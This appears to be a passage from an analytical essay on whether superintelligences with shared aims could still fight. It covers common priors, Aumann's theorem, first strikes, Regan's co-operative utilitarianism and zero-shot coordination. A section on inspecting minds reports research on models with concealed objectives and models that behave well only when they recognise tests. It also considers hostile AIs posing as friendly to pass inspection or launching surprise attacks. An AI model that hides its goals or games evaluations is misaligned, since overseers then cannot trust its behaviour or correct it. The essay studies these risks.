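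The Soviet Union and communist China became allies in 1950 and were open enemies by the late 1960s. According to Lowenthal's *World Communism*, Mao had won power only by disregarding Stalin's instructions about China, yet he had always accepted Stalin as the ideological guide of the world communist movement. After Stalin's death, Mao concluded that Khrushchev was not capable of filling that role and that he would have to lead the movement himself. Both governments could agree that the movement needed one leader, but each wanted the leadership for itself.

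Two superintelligences might agree that the world needs a single highest authority. If they share this as an aim and agree on which of them would govern better, the other can step aside, much as a paperclip maximiser would hand its matter to a more efficient one. If each thinks it would govern better, they share an aim but have different beliefs. If their shared ethics implies that each should seek to rule, they have different aims, even if they agree about everything else.

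The Sino-Soviet split is uncertain evidence because the two governments may not have agreed on ethics. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review* (2008) discusses a history by Lorenz Lüthi, who attributes most of the split to genuine disagreements about the past, present and future of communism. If he is right, the two governments shared a vocabulary more than an ethics. Other explanations cite the long border between two powerful states, or American efforts to drive them apart, rather than ideology. Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, expects no consensus about how much ideology mattered in the Cold War, even if every archive opens. The Arab case is also disputed. *Unity in Action*, a statistical study of Middle Eastern alignments between 1948 and 1993, challenges Walt's claim that Arab states mostly rallied against one another.

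Alliances also break up for reasons that have little to do with ideology. In *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, Walt (1997) lists changes in the threats that members face, doubts about whether allies will keep their word, and domestic politics. Bulgaria went to war with Serbia and Greece over the spoils soon after the three had defeated Turkey in 1913. Some of these causes might not apply to a superintelligence. Leaders can profess an ideology without being motivated by it, and they can attack an alliance to please voters or outflank a domestic rival, whereas a unified AI would have no internal rivals. But states that share an ideology resemble AIs with different principals in that each state looks after a different population. A shared doctrine about history or justice doesn't give them a common aim unless it also requires them to stop putting their own people first.

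### Impartial ethics

A defender of the agreement premise can reply that two superintelligences that reached the correct ethics would not favour their own side. Such an ethics removes the dilemma in the parents' case. If both parents want to maximise the two children's total welfare, each does better by adding 2 to the other's child than by adding 1 to their own, whatever the other parent does, and they end up with the best total, 4. Francis and Charles would both have wanted Milan to go to whoever would govern it best. The reply is correct about any theory that gives everyone common aims. Parfit proves that such a theory can't be directly self-defeating, by much the same reasoning that shows the best joint plan is an equilibrium.

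Many theories that people call impartial don't meet this condition. "Everyone may put their own family first" treats all families alike, but it gives each parent a different aim. So does "every government should defend its own citizens". Kant's ethics is also impartial in that it requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Parfit argues that nobody could rationally will that all parents favour their own children when this would be worse for all the children, so Kantian ethics avoids giving parents different aims in that case. But it can still give agents different aims in other cases. A duty not to lie usually covers only one's own lies, so a person who keeps it may refuse to tell one lie that would prevent five by other people.

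Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, gives everyone a common aim. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. According to Parfit, a consequentialist can also count inequality, deception or violations of rights as bad, and everyone has common aims as long as they all rank outcomes in the same order. Cardinal Newman thought the smallest sin worse than extreme agony for all mankind, but two AIs that held this view would still share an aim if both wanted as little sin in the world as possible, whoever committed it.

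Two AIs could both be consequentialists and still have different aims. Hammerton describes agent-relative consequentialism, in which each agent should bring about the best outcome, but the ranking of outcomes varies between agents. For example, my killing one person might be worse relative to me than your killing several. AIs that agreed on every detail of this theory could therefore rank the same war differently.

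An impartial theory may also recommend partial motives. Parfit thinks the outcome would be worse if people always tried to do what was best overall, because much happiness depends on love for particular people, and someone who loves their children may be unable to let one die to save three strangers. An impartial superintelligence might similarly find it useful to build subordinates that are devoted to the populations they look after. It would need to be able to overrule them when their devotion did more harm than good. Otherwise, the parents' case could arise again between its subordinates and those of the other AI.

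The agreement premise therefore holds only for one kind of ethics, which the makers of an AI have reason to avoid. A superintelligence with common aims would abandon its own principal whenever it could do slightly more good for another AI's principal. A company or government paying to build a superintelligence would probably prefer a loyal one.

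## Shared aims with different beliefs or without trust

Few makers may want to pay for a superintelligence with a common aim, but suppose two makers each build one. Both AIs want as few people as possible to die of disease, no matter where those people live or who saves them. The proof that such AIs have nothing to fight over also assumes that they assign the same probabilities to events and know that they share an aim. Two AIs with different makers could fail to meet either condition, and one such failure can be enough to start a fight.

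### Two plans for one aim

An epidemic threatens 100 people, and A and B can use only one of two plans to treat them. Plan X is a new drug that will save all 100 if it works and nobody if it doesn't. Plan Y is an old drug that is sure to save 50. A gives X a 90% chance of working, and B gives it 10%. Either AI could impose its plan by force, but the disruption would kill 20 people elsewhere. The table shows the net number of lives each AI expects to save.

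| Course of events | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept X | 90 | 10 |
| Both accept Y | 50 | 50 |
| A imposes X | 70 | −10 |
| B imposes Y | 30 | 30 |

A and B both care only about the number of survivors. A expects 70 if it imposes X and 50 if it gives way, while B expects 30 if it imposes Y and 10 if it gives way. Each therefore expects more survivors if it uses force. They would agree on how good any given outcome was, and they rank the plans differently only because they disagree about which outcome each plan would bring.

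Small disagreements would not have this effect. A would sacrifice 20 lives to impose X only if it gives X more than a 70% chance, and B would do so to impose Y only if it gives X less than 30%. These thresholds apply only if the other AI doesn't resist. If both use force and each has an even chance of winning, A expects ½ × 90 + ½ × 50 − 20 = 50, the same as if it gave way. B likewise expects 10 whether it fights or gives way. Open war would need something more, such as overconfidence on both sides. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that war is more likely when the parties disagree about who would win, and that AIs and humans could easily disagree about this because their war would be the first of its kind and would involve new weapons. A war between two superintelligences would also be unprecedented and involve new weapons, so they could easily disagree too.

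Different beliefs also give the AIs less reason to be open with each other. Two AIs with the same aim and the same beliefs gain nothing by keeping secrets. But if their beliefs differ, A might hide a failed trial of X that it considers a fluke, because B would treat the failure as decisive.

There are better options than force. If the AIs tossed a coin between the plans, A would expect 70 and B would expect 30, as much as each would expect from a fight with even odds and no losses. A quick trial that revealed whether X works would be better still. A would expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, and B would expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. Each would expect more from the trial than if the other gave way. Both would prefer the trial to the coin toss even if nearly 25 lives were lost in running it. The dangerous disagreements are therefore the ones that no trial can settle in time, such as whether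 an irreversible step will turn out well, or what a policy will lead to in ten thousand years.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

A famous theorem suggests that rational AIs would not stay at 90% and 10% for long. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is what it assigns afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

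This is because, under a common prior, each AI's probability gives the other AI evidence. Suppose A and B both started at 50%. A then saw evidence that was nine times likelier if X works than if it doesn't, which took it to 90%. B saw separate, equally strong evidence against X, which took it to 10%. When they learn each other's figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both AIs return to 50%. X and Y then each have an expected value of 50 lives, and neither AI would sacrifice 20 lives to get its way.

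The general proof starts with the set of all states of the world that are compatible with what is common knowledge. A's evidence divides this set into groups of states that A cannot tell from one another. A must give the event the same probability, *a*, in every group, since otherwise A's probability would not be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is a weighted average of its probabilities in the groups, so it also equals *a*. B's evidence divides the same set into different groups, but by the same reasoning the event's probability over the whole set equals B's probability, *b*. Both calculations use the same prior and the same set of states, so *a* = *b*.

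Under Aumann's theorem, the AIs don't have to explain their evidence to agree, and they can agree quickly. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, describes a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two agents with a common prior need a number of messages proportional to 1/(*δε*²) for their estimates to come within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*, however many possible states of the world there are. If *ε* and *δ* are both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. AIs on two planets ten light-minutes apart could exchange 1,000 messages in about a week.

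### Whether separate minds would share a prior

Without a common prior, A and B can share every observation and still disagree. Suppose A starts out 90% confident that X works and B starts out 10% confident, and both then see a study whose result is nine times more likely if X works. A's confidence rises to nearly 99% and B's to 50%. They still disagree, but the quarrel ends because B no longer expects Y to save more lives than X. If their priors had been further apart, the same study would have left them ready to fight.

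Economists usually assume that people share a common prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why they are so reluctant to let probabilities vary from person to person when they readily accept that utility functions do. If probabilities are personal too, two superintelligences could both be perfectly rational and still start with different priors, depending on how their makers designed and trained them.

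Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that rational agents can't be so relaxed about where they started. He holds that an agent should treat the process that gave it its prior as one more piece of evidence. To make this precise, he imagines the probabilities that the agent would have assigned before learning which prior it was going to get, and calls them its pre-prior. If *q* is the pre-prior and *p* is the prior, then for every event *E*, a consistent agent must have

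*q*(*E* | the agent receives *p*) = *p*(*E*).

Hanson describes two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who attribute this to their different priors. Under this condition, each must believe that their own prior would have been different only if the chances of an infinite universe had been different too. Each must also believe that the other's prior is connected to those chances only in so far as it varies with their own. That is hard to believe if the difference came from, say, a gene for optimism, because the same laws of inheritance apply to both astronomers. Hanson concludes that if rational agents largely agree on where their priors came from, those priors can't differ.

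Two superintelligences might find this argument easier to apply than humans do, since their makers could keep detailed training records. If the records showed that A favours X because of an engineer's arbitrary choice, A would have a reason to move towards B's view.

But an AI might not be able to meet Hanson's condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later essay on the argument, discusses Wei Dai's example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. To meet the condition, a robot given the higher figure would have to think that other coins favour heads exactly when the programmer's toss assigns that figure. It can't think this, because it knows that the tosses are unrelated. Yet it has broken no law of probability, and the condition doesn't specify what it should believe instead.

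The essay agrees with Hanson that something seems wrong with the robot's position but offers no general way to fix it. It also notes that if two people's beliefs differ only by genetic chance, averaging those beliefs seems reasonable but averaging their values does not, which is awkward because the line between beliefs and values is fuzzy. The line may be just as fuzzy in an AI, since training shapes both at once. Hanson's argument therefore gives two AIs a reason to look for a common prior, but an AI that rejected his condition could keep its own prior without contradicting itself.

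### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi proves that agents with different priors can still reach agreement, partly by finding a common prior, but this can take a huge amount of communication. For two agents and one task, the number of messages in his bound grows in proportion to *D* + 1/(*ε*²*δ*²), where *D* is the number of possible states in the task. If it takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe a state, *D* is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Greater intelligence would not remove the problem, because his result covers agents with unlimited computing power. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages do much worse. The AIs' best hope would be to find a simpler question whose answer was enough to decide what to do.

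Specialisation could make agreement harder even for AIs that started out alike. In the forum post *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, specialists who share a goal but can't follow each other's work are "mutually illegible", and they also disagree about where each field ends. In its example, a decision theorist claims to know things about the future of AI that machine learning researchers don't, and the researchers ignore the theorist's advice. The post raises the questions of whether such a dispute would be handled any differently from a dispute over values, and whether the theorist might end up blocking the researchers' work wherever decision theory gave the theorist an advantage in force.

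Specialists who cannot follow each other's reasoning can still agree, because Aumann's theorem concerns their conclusions rather than how they reached them. A patient can rationally rely on a doctor's 90% estimate without knowing any medicine. Problems arise when one specialist doubts that the other's figure competently summarizes the evidence.

A track record can remove that doubt. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties, such as a doctor and a predictive model, who discuss a long series of cases and learn the true answer after each one. The paper replaces the common prior with a form of calibration. Roughly, when a party says 70%, the event must happen 70% of the time, even among only the cases where the other party's latest forecast was a particular number. Two parties who meet this standard cannot keep saying 90% and 10% about the same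 kind of case, because the event cannot happen both 90% and 10% of the time.

Collina and colleagues prove that over a long enough series, such parties' probabilities come within 0.1 of each other in at least 90% of cases after at most 1,000 rounds of conversation. The parties can also agree on what to do if each names only the action it would recommend, without giving any probabilities. In 90% of cases, at most 100 rounds are then enough for each to consider the other's recommendation worse than its own by no more than a tenth of the full range of utility. In both versions, the conversation also improves on what either party would have done alone.

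This helps two AIs that make thousands of similar decisions together. It helps less with a choice that arises only once, because the AIs have no series of similar cases in which to show calibration. Collina and colleagues extend their guarantees to a single case, but only for parties who share a prior.

### Betting on the disagreement

Two AIs that cannot settle a disagreement may still benefit from it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider principals with different beliefs who build one machine to act for them all. In their example, a robot will decide how to allocate a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice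 when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet between them on the colour.

They prove that this holds generally. A policy is Pareto optimal for two principals exactly when, at every step, the machine maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁(observations) × *E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × *P*₂(observations) × *E*₂[*U*₂]

for some pair of starting weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Here *P*₁(observations) is the probability that the first principal's prior gave to what the machine has seen so far, allowing for the machine's own actions, and *E*₁[*U*₁] is the utility that the first principal would expect from the machine's next step. The second principal's terms work the same way. An efficient machine thus gives more and more weight to whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes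 nine times Bob's. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the machine maximises a fixed combination of their utilities.

Critch and Russell mainly focus on principals who want different things, but their formula also covers principals who share an aim. If *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the same, the machine acts like a single mind that starts with a weighted average of the two priors and updates on evidence in the ordinary way.

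In the epidemic, equal weights would give X a 50% chance of working, so the plans would tie. Suppose the result of an unrelated experiment is due before the AIs must choose. A gives the experiment an 80% chance of success and B gives it 20%. If it succeeds, A's weight rises to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.2, so the chance that X works becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the AIs choose X under the joint policy. If it fails, the chance becomes 0.26, and they choose Y. Before the experiment, A expects the joint policy to save 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 lives, and B expects it to save 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42. Both prefer it to an even chance of imposing their own plan, which A expects to save 70 lives and B expects to save 30.

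The deal is weakest after the bet is settled. If the experiment fails, A still gives X a 90% chance, so it expects 70 from imposing X and only 50 from keeping the deal. Critch and Russell accept that their contracts work only if the principals remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled. Two AIs would need a way to bind themselves to the deal, or to hand the decision to a machine that neither could overrule.

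*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, lists other difficulties. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already learned what it can from the disagreement, but a party might misreport its beliefs to get a better deal. Even with a common aim, A could be tempted to exaggerate its confidence in X because it sincerely thinks this would save more lives. The AIs would also still have to bargain over the starting weights, because Pareto optimality doesn't determine them. Even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal.

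### Two friendly AIs and a first strike

Mistrust can cause a war even if the AIs agree about everything except each other's motives. Suppose A and B have the same aim, but neither is sure that the other shares it. Each must decide whether to hold its fire or launch a surprise attack. The table gives A's utility, which is also B's utility if B is friendly. A hostile B always attacks.

| | B is friendly and holds | B is friendly and strikes | B is hostile and strikes |
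|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| **A strikes** | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose A gives B a 40% chance of being friendly. If a friendly B would hold, A expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0 from holding and 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.6 from striking. If a friendly B would strike, A expects 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.8 from holding and 3.0 from striking. A should therefore strike in either case. If B is friendly and has the same doubts about A, B should strike too. The two friendly AIs then end up with 3 instead of the 10 they would have had if both had held.

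At a 90% chance that B is friendly, the result is reversed, and holding is better whatever a friendly B would do. Holding gives 9.0 against 6.6 for striking if a friendly B would hold, and 6.3 against 3.0 if it would strike. To keep the peace here, each AI only needs to be fairly confident that the other is friendly, without the endless chain of knowledge in Aumann's theorem. Holding is better in both cases when the chance of friendliness is above 50%, and striking is better in both when it is below three in seven, or about 43%. Between those figures, each AI should do the opposite of what it expects a friendly counterpart to do.

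Schelling analysed this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* using the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studies a similar problem among states, a form of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. States that want only security can still come into conflict if they think the other side is too likely to be aggressive.

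A common aim makes the problem less severe than it is for states. A state that waits and is then attacked by a frightened neighbour may lose everything. In the table, an AI in this position still gets 7, because the winner pursues the aim they share. If that 7 were 0, as it might be for a state, it would be better to strike than to wait whenever the other side was going to strike. Two friendly powers could then go to war because each feared the other would strike, even if each was 99% sure of the other's motives. With a common aim, the fear that a friendly AI will strike out of fear is not reason enough to strike unless there is also a substantial chance that the other AI is hostile.

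Kydd argues that states can build trust through costly signals, gestures that an aggressive state would be reluctant to copy. Suppose B dismantles some of its weapons, and A thinks a friendly AI would certainly do this but a hostile one would do it only 20% of the time. A's confidence that B is friendly rises from 40% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 77%, and A should now hold. The signal fails if a patient hostile AI would give up the same weapons to win A's trust and attack later.

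### Inspecting another mind

AIs might have a better way to establish trust than states do. Clifton suggests that they could let their counterparts examine copies of them until the counterparts were satisfied. If complete openness would expose a dangerous weakness, the copies could inspect each other in isolation and send back only the information needed to reach an agreement.

The higher the stakes, the more reliable such an inspection must be. Suppose that friendly AIs always pass and that a fraction *f* of hostile AIs pass by posing as friendly. If A is initially 40% confident that B is friendly, a pass raises its confidence to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*f*). This is above 50% whenever *f* is below two thirds, so an inspection that caught slightly more than a third of impostors would be enough to make A hold. But suppose that holding against a hostile AI has a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, because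 A would permanently lose everything it cares about. A should then hold only if it is about 99.7% sure that B is friendly, and the inspection could miss no more than about one impostor in 500.

Work on present models shows that access to a system's parameters and training data helps auditors find hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A rival superintelligence might supply its parameters, but it could forge the training data, and it would be far better at concealment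 than this model.

Behavioural tests have a different weakness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. A hostile superintelligence with a reason to pass such tests would deliberately behave well when it recognised one.

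Inspectors with a full copy of the AI could try running it thousands of times in simulated situations where a surprise attack seems certain to succeed. If a hostile AI couldn't tell the simulations from reality, it would either attack in some of them and reveal itself, or hold back in all of them and probably hold back in reality as well. The test only works if the simulations can fool a superintelligence. The inspectors would also need proof that the copy matches the AI that controls the weapons, and that AI runs on the rival's hardware in the rival's territory.

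Greater intelligence on both sides might not make verification easier, because it improves concealment as well as inspection. Clifton notes that for very complex civilisations, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run resource-intensive simulations of what they would do. He is most worried about the early period, when AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can examine each other's minds or build more transparent successors. An AI could also need time to redesign itself to be easier to inspect, and if it fears a first strike, it may think the delay is too risky.

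## Failing to coordinate on a shared aim

Suppose two AIs have inspected each other thoroughly, and each knows that they share an aim, assign the same probabilities to events and can trust each other completely. The proof for identical aims shows that their best joint plan is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria, some of them bad. The AIs can end up in a bad one even if each makes the best possible choice given what the other does.

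### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines a world with only two moral agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and cannot influence whether the other pushes theirs. Both care only about how good the world will be, which the table shows for each combination of choices.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

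According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Suppose two agents, Whiff and Poof, each choose whether to push a button. The outcome has a value of 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both push, both act rightly, since either would have lowered the value to 0 by not pushing. They also both act rightly if neither pushes, since pushing alone would have lowered the value to 0. Whiff and Poof can therefore follow act utilitarianism perfectly and get 6 when they could have had 10.

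The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that in such cases rational agents on the same side will act as if they had agreed on the best combination. Regan replies that if it seems obvious that both should push, act utilitarianism isn't the reason. The theory judges Whiff's act by its consequences given what Poof does, so if Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, Whiff shouldn't either.

Regan asks which acts are right given the facts, whatever the agents believe. *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, Sobel's (1985) review of the book, points out that Regan deals only with "fully objective" theories of this kind. An AI that had to choose without knowing the other's choice would go by expected value instead. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push whenever *p* is above 37.5%. Two AIs that had no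 idea what to expect, and so thought the other equally likely to push or not, would both push. They would get stuck at the outcome worth 6 only if each had reason to think the other wouldn't push, such as a long history in which neither had.

Even odds don't always lead to the best outcome, though. Regan changes one number so that the outcome is worth 5 if only Whiff pushes. At even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, while Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing. So Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 5.

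Thinking alike can also be a handicap. In another of Regan's examples, the value is 3 if Whiff and Poof both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If they reason identically and each settles on a definite act, they can get at most 3, because getting 4 requires them to act differently. If each pushes at random 80% of the time, the expected value rises to 3.2, the best any shared random policy can do.

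Bad equilibria can be harder to escape in larger groups. Regan discusses a case from the philosopher Gerald Barnes in which a dictator rules 1,000 people. Regan supposes that an uprising of 500 would succeed, that a smaller one would only get the rebels executed, and that the secret police would catch anyone who tried to organise an uprising. If nobody rebels, everybody satisfies act utilitarianism, because a lone rebel would die for nothing. This would be true even if all 1,000 were perfectly selfless.

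### Hodgson's puzzle about communication

Philosophers have disputed whether talking would help perfect act utilitarians such as Whiff and Poof coordinate. Allan Gibbard argued in 1965 that a group can do worse than it could have even if every member complies with act utilitarianism. D. H. Hodgson went further in his 1967 book *Consequences of Utilitarianism*. In a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, he argues that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than acting on more specific moral rules, even if nobody misapplied the principle.

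Part of Hodgson's case is that perfectly rational act utilitarians would lose the benefits of communication. Suppose Poof and Whiff are two such agents, and Poof tells Whiff, "I will push." Poof has a reason to speak truthfully only if Whiff is likely to believe the statement, and Whiff has a reason to believe it only if Poof has a reason to speak truthfully. Hodgson found nothing outside this circle that would give either of them a reason.

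David Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that the agents know only what he included in his example. They might also know that people in their community usually tell the truth, which would give Whiff a reason to believe Poof and Poof a reason to be truthful. But truth-telling presupposes regular habits of speech and shared expectations about how people use language, and the philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that it is far from clear that ideal act utilitarians could communicate at all.

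Regan takes a position between Hodgson's and his critics'. He accepts that act utilitarians can have a practice of keeping agreements, but denies that their ethics guarantees they will have one. If Whiff and Poof agree to push and then both break the agreement, both act rightly, since either would have made things worse by pushing when the other didn't. So whether an agreement works depends on facts about the parties other than their ethics.

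Those facts would probably help two superintelligences that both learned from human writing. They would share a language and a vast record of people using it to tell the truth. Hodgson's puzzle would be more serious for minds with no common history, which would have to establish a way of communicating before they could rely on it.

### Regan's remedy

Regan calls his own theory co-operative utilitarianism. Under it, each agent should identify everyone who is willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators, both must push. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof is not a co-operator and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either, because that is the best remaining option.

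Agents who follow Regan's theory will together achieve the best outcome they can, however many of them there are. Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can guarantee this. His theory can guarantee it because it also requires agents to follow a particular decision procedure.

The procedure takes time and effort, because each participant has to find out who is willing to co-operate. Regan leaves such effects out of his definition of a successful theory, and argues that the omission weakens his case only slightly. It could matter more for two distant AIs with a deadline, since one might miss its chance to act while still finding out whether the other would co-operate. The procedure also appears circular, because each AI has to identify the other as doing the same thing. Regan reports that one critic dismissed an earlier version of the idea as circular or self-contradictory,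 and he devotes a difficult chapter to showing that it is neither.

Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* proposes a related solution in which utilitarians have "team-reasons" to do their part in what is best for the group, as well as individual reasons to do what is best given what others do. Both solutions help when one plan is clearly best. If two plans tie, a willingness to do one's part doesn't determine which to follow.

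### Strangers with the same reward

Machine-learning researchers study ties of this kind under the name "zero-shot coordination", in which separately trained agents with the same reward have to work together without having practised together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

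Agents usually learn such games by self-play, in which one system trains both players together. In the lever game, self-play agents settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 with their training partners. But each pair's choice is arbitrary, so agents from different pairs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the interchangeable levers for each player during training, so a habit such as "always pull lever 3" stops working. The agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that agents from different pairs can single out, and earn 0.9 with both new partners and training partners.

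They also tested the method on Hanabi, a co-operative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and have to give each other hints. A perfect score is 25. The table shows average two-player scores, including a later result from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025).

| Training method | With training partner | With stranger trained by the same method |
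|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Hu and colleagues) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Self-play with a large bonus for randomness (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The self-play agents were excellent players but misread each other's hints. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

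Forkel and colleagues rewarded agents for acting more randomly during training, which discouraged them from adopting arbitrary conventions and nearly closed the gap between their scores with training partners and with strangers. With a smaller bonus for randomness, the agents scored 24.51 with training partners and 15.45 with strangers. In four-player games with the smaller bonus, they scored 24.59 and 0.31. But in Yokai, another co-operative game, closing the gap took so much randomness that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

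Agents trained separately by the same method may still share code, which would make coordination easier for them than for rival companies' systems. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore built 11 competent versions of Other-Play with different network designs and training details. In Yokai, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 when paired, against 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. These small engineering differences mattered little, but every version used Other-Play, and rival developers might never agree on a method. A common alternative is to train an agent with many different partners, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that this often fails to prepare the agent for new ones.

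### Language models and arbitrary codes

Language models can use the meanings of words to coordinate, which the older agents couldn't. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them both 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without penalty, or she can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. Using the light would earn 10 if they had agreed on a code, but strangers haven't, so they do best to remove the wall and earn 5.

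Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still chose "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" for dog to be the natural convention. Greater capability did not reliably help. The small model Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

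Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short set of shared principles, instructing them to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. The models now consistently removed the wall, but the principles made them too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played.

Models can sometimes do better by relying on shared associations than by playing safe. In another game, models that wrote their strategies as code independently matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order and scored nearly perfectly. Older algorithms would have chosen a safe but lower reward. Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models with different ideas of what is obvious may fail to coordinate even if each is competent alone. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically in English, but in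 German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Superintelligences might predict each other much better than these models do. According to an argument on the forum page *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis*, minds reason more alike as they get better at reasoning, so each could predict the other almost as well as it would predict a copy of itself. This would help in games where both need to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and Dudek, 2026) reports a game in which two language-model agents that couldn't communicate both chose option A and earned 3 and 2. If they had chosen randomly, with the equilibrium probabilities, they would have earned 1.2 each on average. But present models can't always exploit their similarity. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it stopped removing the wall in most games and turned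 the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information.

Similarity also doesn't help when the agents need to do different things, as in Regan's example, where only one should push. Two superintelligences would differ in age and location, so they could adopt a rule such as "the older one pushes", but they would both have to choose the same rule.

### When wasted effort becomes conflict

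So far, agents who failed to coordinate have only lost value or points, and none has attacked another. Conflict becomes possible when two agents have each started a plan that blocks the other's.

Suppose an asteroid is heading for a moon with 100 inhabitants, and the AIs A and B each have an engine on the asteroid. Pushing it north would work as well as pushing it south. Two engines pushing the same way would certainly save everyone, and one engine alone would have an 80% chance of doing so, but two engines pushing in opposite directions would cancel out. The AIs lose contact, A starts pushing north, B starts pushing south, and neither can turn its engine around.

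So far, this only wastes effort. Each AI must now decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep its engine running, shut it down, or keep it running and destroy the other's engine. An attack would disturb the asteroid and lower the surviving engine's chance of success to 75%. The table shows the expected number of survivors.

| | B keeps running | B shuts down | B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
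| **A keeps running** | 0 | 80 | 75 |
| **A shuts down** | 80 | 0 | 75 |
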